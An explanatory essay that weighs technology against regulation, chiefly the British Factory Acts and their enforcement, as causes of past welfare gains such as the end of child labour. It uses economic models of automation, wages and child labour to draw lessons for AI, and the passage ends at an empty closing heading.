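# Did past welfare gains come from technology or from regulation, and what does the answer mean for AI?

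## What does the question mean, and why is it asked about AI?

The Industrial Revolution was Britain's shift to powered machinery and factories, roughly between 1760 and 1850. Most people in industrial countries are now richer and healthier than people were then, work shorter hours, and no longer send young children out to earn. Historians and economists disagree about why. Some mainly credit the machines and the wealth they produced. Others credit laws, factory inspectors and organised workers, and think that without them the owners would have kept most of the new wealth.

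The same disagreement now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence, and people on both sides treat the Industrial Revolution as the nearest thing to a precedent. On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the United Nations Security Council that AI could resemble a renaissance or "a new industrial revolution of upheaval and disarray", and asked for international standards, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). A day earlier, President Trump had told the UN that the United States rejected global regulation of AI and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution". At the Security Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any new global governance structure and invited allies to share in the technology's benefits, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News'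 *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

Koopman (2026), in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, replied that Altman had the history backwards. Around 1800, one in three English children died before the age of five, compared with about one in 200 today. Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, fears that regulation would let established companies and officials decide who benefits from AI. But sewers, vaccines, factory laws and the vote arrived alongside the machines over those two centuries, so the mortality figures show the size of the improvement but not its cause.

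O'Connor (2026) observes in a *Financial Times* column that people often argue about the past as a substitute for arguing about the future. She doubts that wage statistics can settle the argument about the past. The data are patchy, and, as the historian E. P. Thompson pointed out, some of the fiercest fights of the period were about health, hours, child labour, security and independence, which a cost-of-living index leaves out. "Welfare" therefore has to mean more than pay.

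### The child labour precedent

The most explicit argument from that past to a future with AI is about child labour, meaning work by children for pay or to produce goods for sale. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make it in *Life after work*. All three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation, a hypothetical state in which AI and robots can do all work more cheaply than people.

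Barnett and colleagues begin with child labour. In traditional agricultural societies, children began to help at about five because families were too poor to keep anyone idle. Then reapers, steel ploughs and combine harvesters on farms, and power looms, electric motors and assembly lines in factories, raised output per hour of work. Families who no longer depended on a child's wage stopped sending the child to work. In this account, people responded by coming to see childhood as a time for school and play, and governments built mass schooling and outlawed child labour. Barnett and colleagues expect adult work to decline in a similar way. They predict that wages will collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but that people will be rich, and that future laws may treat human labour as superfluous or even inhumane.

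Barnett and colleagues write that the change was "partly a consequence of politics" but "ultimately enabled by economic forces". A country can become rich enough to do without child labour and still not end it. If "enabled" means only that poor societies could not have afforded to keep every child in school, few people would disagree. The contested claim is that once countries were rich enough, child labour ended more or less by itself, and they give no figures on child labour that would show this.

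The dates also fit this account less neatly than its proponents imply. In 1802, Parliament passed the first of the Factory Acts, the British laws that regulated working ages, hours and conditions in factories. That was about three decades before the mechanical reaper and more than a century before Ford's moving assembly line. A law may change nothing in practice, so the early date proves little by itself, but reformers clearly did not wait until machines had made working families rich.

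The analogy also has a gap. Families could give up a child's wage, presumably because adults' earnings bought more. But by Barnett and colleagues' own account, adults' earnings would disappear under full automation. People would then have to get their income from property or government payments, and the group forecasts that governments will redistribute enough of it.

### "Nothing automatic", and a middle position

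In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, MIT economists who later won a Nobel prize, dispute the expectation that gains spread by themselves. "There is nothing automatic about new technologies bringing widespread prosperity", they write, in a line quoted at the start of Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Simon Johnson about Technology and Prosperity*. They argue that whether this happens is an economic, social and political choice.

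Acemoglu and Johnson grant that people today are far better off than their ancestors, and in a passage quoted in Roberts's review on the left-wing site Left Horizons, they call scientific and technological progress the "bedrock" of any future shared gains. However, they write that shared prosperity emerged "because, and only when", people changed both the direction of technology and the way society divided the proceeds. In MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023), Johnson credits these changes to stronger labour and elected government. He describes "a 100-year struggle" before British workers got any share of the gains in textiles and railways, and contrasts it with the three decades after the Second World War, when Americans shared the proceeds of growth widely. Loungani (2023), in *Live Long and Prosper*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, makes the moral point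 by imagining a worker whom a robot is about to replace. The worker is told that a great-great-great-grandchild will benefit and that it would be selfish to object.

"Only when" is a strong claim, and a handful of technologies that helped ordinary people without such a struggle would weaken it. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, complains that the two economists pick odd examples. Their list of inventions that "brought nothing like shared prosperity" includes the work of Fritz Haber, the German chemist whose process for making ammonia underlies synthetic fertiliser. Haber also worked on poison gas, but a test of shared prosperity that excludes fertiliser is very demanding.

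A middle position holds that wealth made reform practical and law then extended it to everyone. A family that cannot eat without a child's wage will evade a ban. Once most families can manage without that wage, a ban becomes popular and enforceable, and it reaches the households and employers that would otherwise have kept using child labor. *Child Labor and Economic Development* (Edmonds and Theoharides, 2020) describes child labor as both a cause and a consequence of poverty. Children's work holds down the wages of unskilled adults and discourages employers from adopting technology that needs skilled workers, so a country may grow faster if it gets children out of work.

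These positions lead to different predictions, which can be checked against the evidence. If wealth produced nearly all the gains, child labour should have fallen about as fast in places without a law against it as in places with one. If law could produce them alone, bans should have worked in poor places too. On the middle view, a ban should work best where incomes have already risen and do little where families are desperately poor.

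### The machines in order

Before the 1760s people in Britain spun and wove mostly by hand, many of them at home. Spinning was mechanized before weaving. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the mid-1760s, let one person spin many threads at once. In 1769 Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, which ran on a water wheel and so was used in mills rather than homes. From the 1780s mill owners began to install steam engines, which let them build away from rivers. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but mill owners adopted power looms in large numbers only from the 1820s.

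Mechanisation, the use of machines to replace or assist human work, eliminated hand spinning as an occupation in little more than fifty years, according to the historian Benjamin Schneider, whom O'Connor cites. Hand spinning had employed almost a sixth of women and children, some 8% of the whole population. The new machines created jobs, but often for other people. Many former spinners found only seasonal and insecure farm work, and some found none.

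Factories came later to the United States. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, began water-powered spinning in Rhode Island in 1790, and by 1815 a company in Waltham, Massachusetts, was spinning and weaving under one roof. Sewing machines were becoming popular around 1860. Large-scale industry spread across the country mostly after the Civil War, and electric power followed from the end of the century. States then passed child labour laws at different dates, which lets economists compare them.

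### Three questions inside one

The question of whether technology or regulation produced past welfare gains combines three questions: what made the gains possible, what spread them, and what determined when they happened. A person can answer "technology" to one and "politics" to another without contradiction.

There is little dispute that technology made the welfare gains possible, since Parliament could not have shared out wealth that nobody was producing. Output per person in the United Kingdom grew by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652, and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913 (Clancy 2026, *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*). The faster rate cut the time output per person takes to double from about 990 years to 68.

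How the gains from technology are shared is a separate question from how large they are. Harford (2026), in *Liberated by technology (again)*, describes a Connecticut firm that in 1860 employed 400 people with sewing machines to make as many shirts as 2,000 hand stitchers. Output per worker was five times as high, but pay was only a third higher, at $4 a week against $3 for hand sewing. The rest of the gain must have gone to others, perhaps to the owner as profit or to customers as cheaper shirts, and the machine did not determine the split. Harford also reports a study of nineteenth-century Massachusetts by the economists Philipp Ager and Davide Coluccia, who concluded that the sewing machine drew working-class women into paid jobs and later marriage, while wealthier women, with less sewing to do at home, married earlier and had more children.

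Two explanations for why living standards lagged behind new technology are easy to confuse. Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) draws on the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. Living standards were therefore slow to improve partly because the machines took time to spread. In Johnson's hundred years of struggle, the output exists but workers lack the bargaining power to claim a share of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Engels’ Pause* (2026), on the Northern Irish politics blog Slugger O'Toole, the retired teacher Arnold Carton objects to cheerful AI forecasts mainly because of the wait, since gains for later generations were little comfort to the two generations who lived through the disruption. People who blame slow diffusion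 will want to speed AI up, while those who blame weak bargaining power will want to change who gets paid.

Both kinds of delay could look different this time. O'Connor notes that Britain industrialised without universal suffrage, legal trade unions or a modern welfare state, and she sees little reason to expect wages to behave today as they did then. Kishtainy points out that governments now have policy tools they lacked in the early nineteenth century. The size of the change is also uncertain. Clancy estimates that an acceleration like that of the Industrial Revolution, measured against the normal year-to-year swings in growth, would raise growth in the leading economies to about 2.8% a year, while some forecasters expect 20% or more from AI. Even the people building AI distinguish between what it can produce and who will benefit. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects AI to dwarf what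 people could do with steam engines or electricity, but adds that widespread flourishing is "not guaranteed". The same month, OpenAI called for a rethink of the tax system and the length of the workday, though Fortune (2026) reported that many readers doubted its motives.

### How to tell what a law changed

Every claim in this dispute depends on what would have happened without the machine, law or event in question. For example, the claim that a law ended child labour implies that more children would have kept working without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it.

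One common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a law affected with the change in a similar, unaffected group. In an invented example, Northshire county bans work by children under 14 and Southshire county does nothing. The figures are the shares of children aged 10 to 13 who work.

| County | Before the ban | Ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northshire (ban) | 30% | 18% | down 12 points |
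| Southshire (no ban) | 26% | 20% | down 6 points |

Child labour fell by 12 points in Northshire, which had a ban, and by 6 points in Southshire, which had none. If Northshire would have followed the same path as Southshire without the ban, its share would have dropped to 24%. The ban then accounts for the remaining 6 points, half of the fall, and a politician who credits it with all 12 is overstating its effect.

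The estimate is reliable only if that condition holds. Suppose Northshire's legislators passed the ban because parents there were already taking children out of the mills faster than in Southshire. Then the estimated effect of the law would include a decline that would have happened anyway. The estimate would also be too high if Northshire's employers moved their child workers over the border, because that would raise Southshire's figure.

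The method also leaves the shared 6-point fall unexplained. Higher wages, new machines or a change in what parents thought proper might have caused it, and all of these reached both counties. To measure the effect of mechanisation, a researcher would need places that mechanised at different speeds but were otherwise alike, and no country matched Britain in everything except steam power.

The arithmetic also cannot always divide the credit between the law and wealth. Suppose that if Northshire had been poorer, every family would have lied to the inspectors about its children's ages, and the ban would have achieved nothing. Then the 6 points that the method assigns to the law required both the law and the wealth, and there is no correct way to split them.

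## How can machines help or harm workers when no law intervenes?

Even if Northshire had no child labour law, inspectors or unions, new machines would change what its people earned and whether they sent their children to work. Economists have a fairly standard account of how this happens, in which workers can lose as well as gain.

### From the machine to the wage

When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it must compete for the remaining jobs, which pushes pay down. But the machine also makes the product cheaper. Customers buy more of it, or spend what they save on something else, so employers hire more people for the tasks that machines cannot yet do. Over a longer period, employers also create tasks that did not exist before, such as driving a train.

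*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how machines both helped and harmed British cotton workers within about forty years. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, with power-assisted machines, it took 300 hours. Yarn became cheap while people still wove by hand, so the trade needed far more weavers, and many former spinners took up weaving. By one account, a handloom weaver in the 1780s and 1790s earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

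Then mill owners mechanised weaving too. A handloom weaver's weekly earnings fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to just over 8 in 1820. Spinning already ran on machines, so cheaper cloth did not create another large hand trade for the weavers to move into. In 1820 factories employed about 11,000 people in weaving, while 240,000 still worked at handlooms. The power loom cannot explain the whole fall, though. Piece rates were dropping soon after 1800, and Britain still had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to enter, so the many newcomers that cheap yarn had attracted probably drove pay down as well.

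David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him, though nobody has found the moment when it did. Other historians find the chapter less gloomy and think he still expected demand for labour to recover in the long run.

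A machine can raise workers' output and still lower their pay. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers. If output per worker is 100 and the labour share is 60%, the average wage is 60. Suppose a machine then raises output per worker to 120. If the labour share falls to 54%, the wage rises to about 65, but if it falls to 45%, the wage drops to 54. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives the percentage change in the wage as roughly the percentage rise in output per worker minus the percentage fall in the labour share. The worst machines for workers are therefore those that replace many people but are only slightly cheaper than they were, because they add hardly any output.

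Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue in *Automation and New Tasks* that new tasks always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, new tasks mattered little in Britain before the railways of the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850.

Other economists are more optimistic about automation itself. *Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) shows that, under plausible assumptions, average wages rise if machines and other investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and the data suggest that they do. Roughly, owners keep buying cheap machines until another one would earn no more than the usual return, and the rest of the extra output goes to workers. An earlier version of the paper added the condition that the technology must not weaken competition between firms. The result applies to the average worker after owners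 have had time to invest, so it is compatible with what happened to the weavers.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the labour share in each of the twelve industrial countries they studied is higher than the level that would maximise wages, so automation that lowered the share would raise average pay. They estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16% of the growth in American real wages (pay adjusted for inflation) between 1954 and 2019. They assume that firms compete and that better technology caused the fall. If firms' market power caused it, they would expect wages to fall too. Their estimate also uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which changes with the unit used to measure capital, so the 16% is a rough figure at best.

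### Who gets the gain

Supply and demand often leave something for an employer and a worker to divide, and the split depends on the worker's bargaining power. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that British workers had very little, since they had no legal unions and, before 1832, fewer than one in ten adult men could vote. Factory owners agreed among themselves not to hire people who had quit another mill nearby, and the government did not enforce its ban on such agreements against employers. The state therefore did intervene in the labour market, mostly on the employers' side, so the early factory system was not really a case of machines without law.

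If workers lack bargaining power, a machine that makes their labour more valuable may still raise their pay very little. But bargaining power also gives employers a reason to automate. Suppose a union has won a wage of 15 for people who could earn 10 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for 12. The employer saves 3 by buying the machine. The worker moves to a job that produces 10, while the machine uses up resources worth 12, so the economy is 2 worse off.

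Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, looked for this effect in American data from 1980 to 2016. They estimate that automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than those workers could get elsewhere, and that this explains a fifth of the relative wage loss among the groups most exposed to automation. They also estimate that this effect cancelled 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation. These estimates assume that the extra pay does not adjust. In the example, a union that accepted 11 would keep the job, and its members would still earn more than they could elsewhere.

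### Why parents send children to work

Adult pay matters for child labour because parents usually decide whether a child works. The standard model, from Basu and Van's *The Economics of Child Labor* (1998), has two assumptions. Under the "luxury axiom", a child's free time is a luxury, so parents send children to work only when the family's other income is very low. The "substitution axiom" is that adults can do the work that children do.

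Basu and Van give evidence for the first assumption, which contradicts the popular picture of greedy parents. Even in very poor countries, children whose families are not poor seldom work. The economist Claudia Goldin found that in late nineteenth-century Philadelphia, children were less likely to work the more their fathers earned, and more likely to work if their fathers lost their jobs.

In a simple example, 100 families each have one adult, who always works, and one child. A child does half an adult's work for half the pay, and parents send the child to work only if the adult wage is below 8. Employers pay less when labour is plentiful, so the adult wage starts at 20 and falls by 0.1 for each working adult and 0.05 for each working child.

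If all the children work, total labour is 150 and the adult wage is 5. Each child earns 2.5, so each family has 7.5. Since the adult wage is below 8, every parent keeps sending the child to work. One family can't change this alone, because keeping its child at home would raise the adult wage by only 0.05 and reduce the family's income to 5.05.

If all the children stay at home, total labour is 100, the adult wage is 10, and each family has 10. Since 10 is above 8, no parent wants to send a child to work. The same families, with the same machines, can therefore remain in either situation indefinitely. A ban that everyone obeyed would move them from 7.5 to 10, and Parliament could then repeal it and the children would still stay at home. The adult wage is exactly 8 when 40 children work. If a ban left more than 40 at work, the wage would stay below 8, and parents would keep looking for ways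 around it.

In this example employers pay for the families' gain. If the wage equals what the last unit of labour adds to output, banning child labour cuts total output from 1,875 to 1,500. Families' income rises from 750 to 1,000, but the amount left for owners falls from 1,125 to 500, so mill owners would probably fight such a ban.

Kenneth Swinnerton, of the US Department of Labor, and Carol Ann Rogers, of Georgetown University, point out in a 1999 comment, also titled *The Economics of Child Labor*, that the outcome in which every child works exists only because working families receive none of the owners' 1,125 in profits. If each family received 3, which would take about a quarter of the profits in total, it would have 8 without the child's pay and would keep the child at home. An economy productive enough to end child labour with a ban could therefore also end it by sharing profits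 more widely.

If better machines raised the 20 in the wage formula to 24, the adult wage would be 9 even with every child at work. That is above 8, so parents would withdraw their children from work, and the wage would rise to 14. Child labour would end without a law, and a ban would change nothing.

Finally, suppose the adult wage is 6 however many people work. This might be roughly true of a small country whose factories sell abroad and would lose their customers if they raised prices. Each family earns 9 with the child working. A ban takes away the child's 3 and doesn't raise the adult's pay, so the family is left with 6.

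| Adult wage | If all children work | If no child works | Without a law | Family income under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minus 0.1 × labour | 5 | 10 | Either outcome can last | Rises from 7.5 to 10 |
| 24 minus 0.1 × labour | 9 | 14 | Children stay at home | Stays at 14 |
| Always 6 | 6 | 6 | Children work | Falls from 9 to 6 |

By Basu and Van's general rule, a ban on child labor leaves poor families worse off if the adult wage rises by less than the child used to earn.

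A ban that covers only some employers can fail even when the wage responds to the supply of labour. Suppose that, in the first row of the table, the law covers factories that use half of all labour. Those factories can replace their child workers with adults from other employers, who can then hire the children. Wages do not change, and all 100 children still work. In this example, a partial ban has an effect only when it covers more than two-thirds of the labour.

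### How far to trust the model

The model describes children who work for pay, but most working children do not. In household surveys from 36 mostly poor countries around 2000, Edmonds and Pavcnik (2005), in *Child Labor in the Global Economy*, found that about 21% of children aged 5 to 14 worked on the family's farm or in its business, while only 2.4% worked for pay outside the household. The example therefore fits a mill town better than a farming village, where a family with more land may have more work for its children. Fan (2011), in *The Luxury Axiom, the Wealth Paradox, and Child Labor*, notes that several studies have found a "wealth paradox", in which children of better-off households work more, and tries to reconcile it with Basu and Van's assumptions.

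Higher pay can also draw children towards either school or work. A boom that raises adults' wages usually raises children's wages too, so the family gives up more income for each hour a child spends at school. The effect can depend on which parent's wage rises. Brown, Deardorff and Stern (2002) explain in their review of the theory, *The Determinants of Child Labor*, that a rise in a father's wage tends to favour schooling. A rise in a mother's wage adds to family income, but it may also draw her out of the house and leave a child to do the housework.

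The substitution axiom holds less well for some jobs than for others. If only a small child could crawl under a moving machine to clean it, removing children would not increase the demand for adults, and might reduce that demand if the machine had to stop. Mechanisation can also change how well the axiom holds, by creating or eliminating jobs that suit children.

Other economists have also modelled this kind of trap, some of them using social norms or parents' inability to borrow, according to a column by Juan Manuel Puerta on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research. Basu and Van report the economist Albert Hirschman's suggestion that a ban on child labour might change what parents think is right, so that they would keep their children at home even if they became poor again and the law disappeared. In Barnett and colleagues' history, by contrast, attitudes changed after people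 became wealthier, and the law changed after that.

### What each case would look like in the records

Adult pay helps to separate the three cases. If better machines ended child labour, adult pay should have risen before children left work, with or without a law. If a ban moved families out of a trap, adult pay should have risen after the ban, most of all where many children had worked, and child labour should have stayed low after inspectors lost interest. If the wage did not respond to the supply of labour, a ban should not have changed adult pay, and families should have lied about their children's ages, become poorer, or found the children work that the law did not cover.

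The trap also makes it hard to judge a law in retrospect, because a ban that worked as in the first row of the table would constrain nobody after a few years. A historian who finds that a ban constrained nobody by 1900 therefore can't conclude from that alone that it never mattered.

Basu and Van tentatively suggest that Britain passed through all the stages. Early in the nineteenth century it may have been too poor to do without child labour. By the middle of the century the economy may have been able to settle either with or without child labour, and by 1900 only without it. If so, a child labour law would have been hard to enforce and of doubtful benefit in 1802, useful around 1850 and redundant by 1900. These dates are guesses, because Basu and Van do not estimate the wage at which British parents withdrew their children from work.

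### Harm that wages and prices leave out

Higher pay does not necessarily make work or towns safer. One reason is external cost, which is harm to people outside a transaction that the price does not reflect. Suppose that each week a mill owner could burn cleaner fuel for an extra £10, and that smoke from the dirty fuel does £30 of damage to the neighbours' lungs and washing. Neither the owner nor the people who buy the cloth pay the £30, so the owner keeps burning the dirty fuel, although the town would be £20 better off with the clean fuel. The neighbours could jointly pay the owner to switch, but thousands of households would have to agree, and each would prefer that the others paid.

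Sewage posed the same problem. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and Acemoglu and Johnson quote a report that in parts of the town 33 privies served 7,095 people. A landlord who saved money on drains bore little of the harm from the cholera and typhoid that spread as a result. A family with rising wages could move to a cleaner street but could not pay for the sewers the whole town needed.

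Automation itself may have an external cost. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a firm that saves wages by replacing workers with AI but ignores the spending that other firms lose when those workers have less money. In the model, firms therefore automate more than is good for them as a group. Falling wages reduce the incentive to automate but do not remove the problem. The problem would be much smaller if displaced workers quickly found jobs that paid as well.

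Basu and Van warn that economists too often use "externalities" as a catch-all justification for intervening, so economists should ask who bears a given harm and why they cannot bargain over it. A mill worker who loses a finger agreed to take the job, so the injury is not a harm to an outsider. In a well-informed labour market, dangerous jobs would have to pay more. Suppose workers demanded an extra £5 a year to stand next to an unfenced machine, and a fence cost £3 a year per worker. The employer would put up the fence to save money, even without an inspector.

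This fails if workers do not know the risk. Cotton dust damages the lungs over many years, and someone who has just left a farm has no way of knowing that. If applicants do not ask for the extra £5, the fence costs the employer £3 and saves nothing. An employer with a safer mill has trouble using that to recruit, because applicants cannot easily check the claim. Workers who do know the risk still need somewhere else to work, and local owners removed that option by agreeing not to hire one another's former workers.

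Children were in the weakest position because they took the risk for a wage their parents had accepted. Schooling involves a similar mismatch, since an extra year at school might have added more to a child's lifetime earnings than a year in the mill paid, but Brown and colleagues point out that a poor family usually cannot borrow against a child's future earnings.

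## What did the Factory Acts require, and who enforced them?

The first Factory Act, in 1802, covered the children with the least bargaining power, paupers whom early cotton mills took from workhouses and orphanages as apprentices. The mills gave them food, clothes and a bed instead of wages. Tuttle, an economic historian, cites an estimate that around 1784 apprentices made up a third of the workers in country mills. The Act limited apprentices to twelve hours of work a day and banned night work. In 1819 Parliament set a minimum age of nine for cotton mills and applied the twelve-hour limit to everyone under 16 there.

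Both laws depended on local magistrates. In 1802 Parliament told the magistrates of each county to appoint two visitors a year, with no stake in the mills, to inspect them. Many evidently did not do so. In the *Factories Act 1833*, Parliament conceded that employers had evaded the earlier laws, partly because nobody had the specific job of enforcing them. The act created four paid inspectors.

### From cotton mills to almost every factory

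The 1833 Act covered powered mills that worked cotton, wool, flax, silk and similar fibres, but not lace. Children under 9 could not work in them, except in silk mills. Those aged 9 to 12 could work up to 9 hours a day and 48 a week. Every Monday they had to bring their employer a ticket showing that they had spent two hours at school on six days of the previous week. People aged 13 to 17 could work up to 12 hours a day, but not at night.

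Mills ran for longer than a child could legally work, so owners who obeyed the Act often hired children in relays, with three children working eight hours each in place of two working twelve. In 1844 Parliament replaced the relays with a system that was easier to check. It lowered the minimum age from nine to eight and allowed children aged eight to twelve to work six and a half hours a day, either before or after the midday break, on condition that they attended school for three hours. These children became known as half-timers. An inspector who saw the same child working in the morning and the afternoon on the same day had found an offence, unless the mill used an alternative arrangement of ten hours on alternate days.

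The 1844 Act limited women's hours for the first time, according to the inspector R. W. Cooke-Taylor, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1844 Factory Act*. It also required employers to fence dangerous machinery and banned children from cleaning machines in motion, and UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* describes it as in effect Britain's first health and safety act.

| Year | Whom the law covered | Main limits | Who enforced it |
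|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in textile mills | 12 hours a day, no night work | Visitors appointed by magistrates |
| 1819 | Children in cotton mills | Minimum age 9; 12 hours a day | Magistrates |
| 1833 | Under-18s in most powered textile mills | Minimum age 9; 48 hours a week to age 12; 69 hours at 13–17 | Four inspectors |
| 1842 | Mines | No women, girls or boys under 10 underground | A mines inspector |
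| 1844 | Textile mills, now including women | Half-time work and school at 8–12; 12 hours a day for women and ages 13–17 | Inspectors and sub-inspectors |
| 1847 | Women and ages 13–17 in textile mills | 10 hours a day, 58 a week | The same |
| 1850 | The same | 10½ hours, within a fixed 12-hour period | The same |
| 1860 | Coal mines | Boys of 10 and 11 underground only if they could read and write or attended school | Mines inspectors |
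| 1867 | Larger factories in other trades, and small workshops | Half-time work from age 8 | Factory inspectors; for workshops, local authorities until 1871 |
| 1878 | Almost all manufacturing | Minimum age 10, then half-time work | Factory inspectors |
| 1880 | All children | Compulsory school from 5 to 10 | School boards and attendance committees |

For thirty years after 1833, the Acts applied to little except textiles. Parliament added bleaching and dyeing works in 1860 and six more industries in 1864, including pottery and match-making. The 1867 law on small workshops repeated the mistake of 1802 by relying on local authorities for enforcement, and in 1871 Parliament gave the job to the factory inspectors. By 1878 the inspectors were responsible for almost all of manufacturing, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)*. Farm work and domestic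 service stayed outside the Factory Acts.

School attendance laws reached the children the Factory Acts missed. The Education Act of 1870 set up local boards to provide schools, and the boards could choose to make attendance compulsory. An 1876 Act barred most children under ten from employment, and from 1880 every district had to enforce attendance up to age ten. Older children could leave once they had reached a set standard. These laws were harder to evade by moving children to a farm or a back room, because a school officer could notice that a child was missing without knowing where the child was working.

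### Four men for 4,000 mills

The four inspectors had to supervise about 4,000 mills. According to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*, this was far too few inspectors, and evasion was widespread. The inspectors could enter a mill at any hour. Their assistants, called superintendents, did much of the visiting but had no right to enter the rooms where children worked at the machines. Mill owners wanted to keep them out. They told Nassau Senior, an Oxford economist who toured the cotton districts in 1837, that no regiment could keep discipline if officials were free to ask the privates for grievances. In 1844 the superintendents became sub-inspectors and gained the right to enter.

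*Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) finds that the inspectorate began as a source of jobs for politicians' friends. A member of one workers' committee described the first four inspectors as a lawyer without clients, a failed merchant, a poor aristocrat and a friend of someone important. Inspectors paid their travel costs out of their £1,000 salaries and often stayed with the owners whose mills they were inspecting. One superintendent seems to have pocketed fines. Another, Daniel Webster, lost his post for taking money from mill owners.

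Leonard Horner, a geologist and son of a linen merchant, had also lobbied a political patron for his post and stayed with mill owners. But after he took charge of the Lancashire district in 1836, he enforced the law more strictly than his colleagues. In his first five weeks he inspected 596 mills and started proceedings against 114 owners. That is about twenty mills per working day, so his superintendents presumably made some of the visits. In Scotland his colleague James Stuart preferred speaking privately with owners to prosecuting them, and Cawood reports frequent suggestions that Stuart was open to bribery or social pressure. An owner's chance of prosecution therefore depended a good deal on which inspector had the district.

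### False ages and hidden hours

To apply an age limit, an inspector had to know how old a child was. England and Wales began registering births only in July 1837, so no 13-year-old had a birth certificate before 1850. The 1833 Act relied instead on surgeons, who had to certify that a young child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old.

Errors in age certificates mattered most at 13, when the limit on a child's working day rose from eight hours to twelve. Horner believed that at least half the children working under certificates of 13 were really 12 or younger. Parents gained wages from a false certificate and employers gained labour, so only the child had a reason to object in the surgery. False certificates also spared owners from hiring relays of children. In Horner's district, 524 of 1,289 mills used relays in May 1837, and he thought the number would have been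 much higher if the certificates had been honest. From 1844, only surgeons appointed for the purpose could issue certificates.

Relays could hide overwork. The 1833 Act let people aged 13 to 17 work their twelve hours at any time between 5:30 a.m. and 8:30 p.m. A 15-year-old working at a loom at 8 p.m. was within the legal limit if she had started at 8 a.m., but probably not if she had started at 6 a.m. With hundreds of workers on staggered shifts, an inspector would have had to track each of them all day to detect overwork.

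After 1847, owners used staggered shifts, or relays, of women and young people to keep mills running for longer than ten hours. In August 1849 the Home Office told Horner that the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, thought it "inexpedient" to prosecute them. Horner replied that relays defeated the main purpose of the law, and Grey backed down. A court then ruled in 1850 that relays were lawful. Parliament compromised that year by letting women and young people work half an hour longer each day, but requiring them all to work between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. or between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. Finding a 15-year-old at a loom at eight in the evening was now enough to prove an offence. An 1853 Act, which Horner drafted, banned relays of children too.

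Some evasion was cruder. In 1849 a sub-inspector found under-age children hidden in the latrines of a mill at Earby, on the border of Lancashire and Yorkshire. An earlier visit had found nothing wrong, but that night a worker sent an anonymous tip-off. Cawood says that many of Horner's most spectacular successes came from such tip-offs.

### Fines, and the men who set them

The 1833 Act set fines of £1 to £20, and the court could go below £1 if the offence was neither wilful nor grossly negligent. An employer owed only one penalty a day for each type of offence, however many children were involved. An owner fined £1 for overworking 80 children on one day therefore paid threepence a child, when boys of 11 and 12 in an example of Horner's earned about sixpence a day.

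Many of the magistrates owned mills. An Act of 1831 had disqualified mill owners from judging factory cases, but Parliament repealed it in 1833 and left the disqualification out of the new law. In a letter that Senior printed in his *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837), Horner described a mill owner who sat alone to hear a charge against his own sons, and another who tried his brother. In every such case the magistrates imposed the lowest penalty they could, sometimes for a second or third offence.

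In June 1837 Horner prosecuted the Ashworths of Bolton, who were known as good employers and whom he knew socially. The owners sat beside the magistrates in court. The magistrates dismissed three charges on technicalities and fined the firm £3 on the other three, plus costs of £2 11s. Cawood concludes that paying such sums was cheaper than giving up child workers. Horner prosecuted the firm again in 1840, using a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted employing an under-age child. The magistrates agreed that the offence had taken place, but they acquitted the firm and fined the boy's father £1.

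The success rate of prosecutions is less clear. Horner complained in 1849 that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven cases, but he was only one inspector, and it was a bad year. A. E. Peacock took a more favourable view in a 1984 article on the "successful prosecution" of the Acts, which drew replies in 1985 from Bartrip, in *Success or failure?*, and Nardinelli, in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts*. A conviction rate would be a poor measure anyway, because some cases ended in a bargain. An official list reproduced by The National Archives includes William Kirk of Burnley, who had employed two young people without surgeons' certificates. He paid £3 plus £1 in costs, and one summons was dropped "in consideration of the state of trade".

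Even so, the Acts had some effect. In an undated report on The Peel Web, a history site, Horner wrote that most mills fairly observed the main provisions, although he had to prosecute many others. The owners' reaction also suggests that enforcement burdened them. In 1855 they formed an association against the factory laws, published a pamphlet by the writer Harriet Martineau, and petitioned for Horner's dismissal. Grey reprimanded him but kept him on.

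### What opponents said, and the last hour

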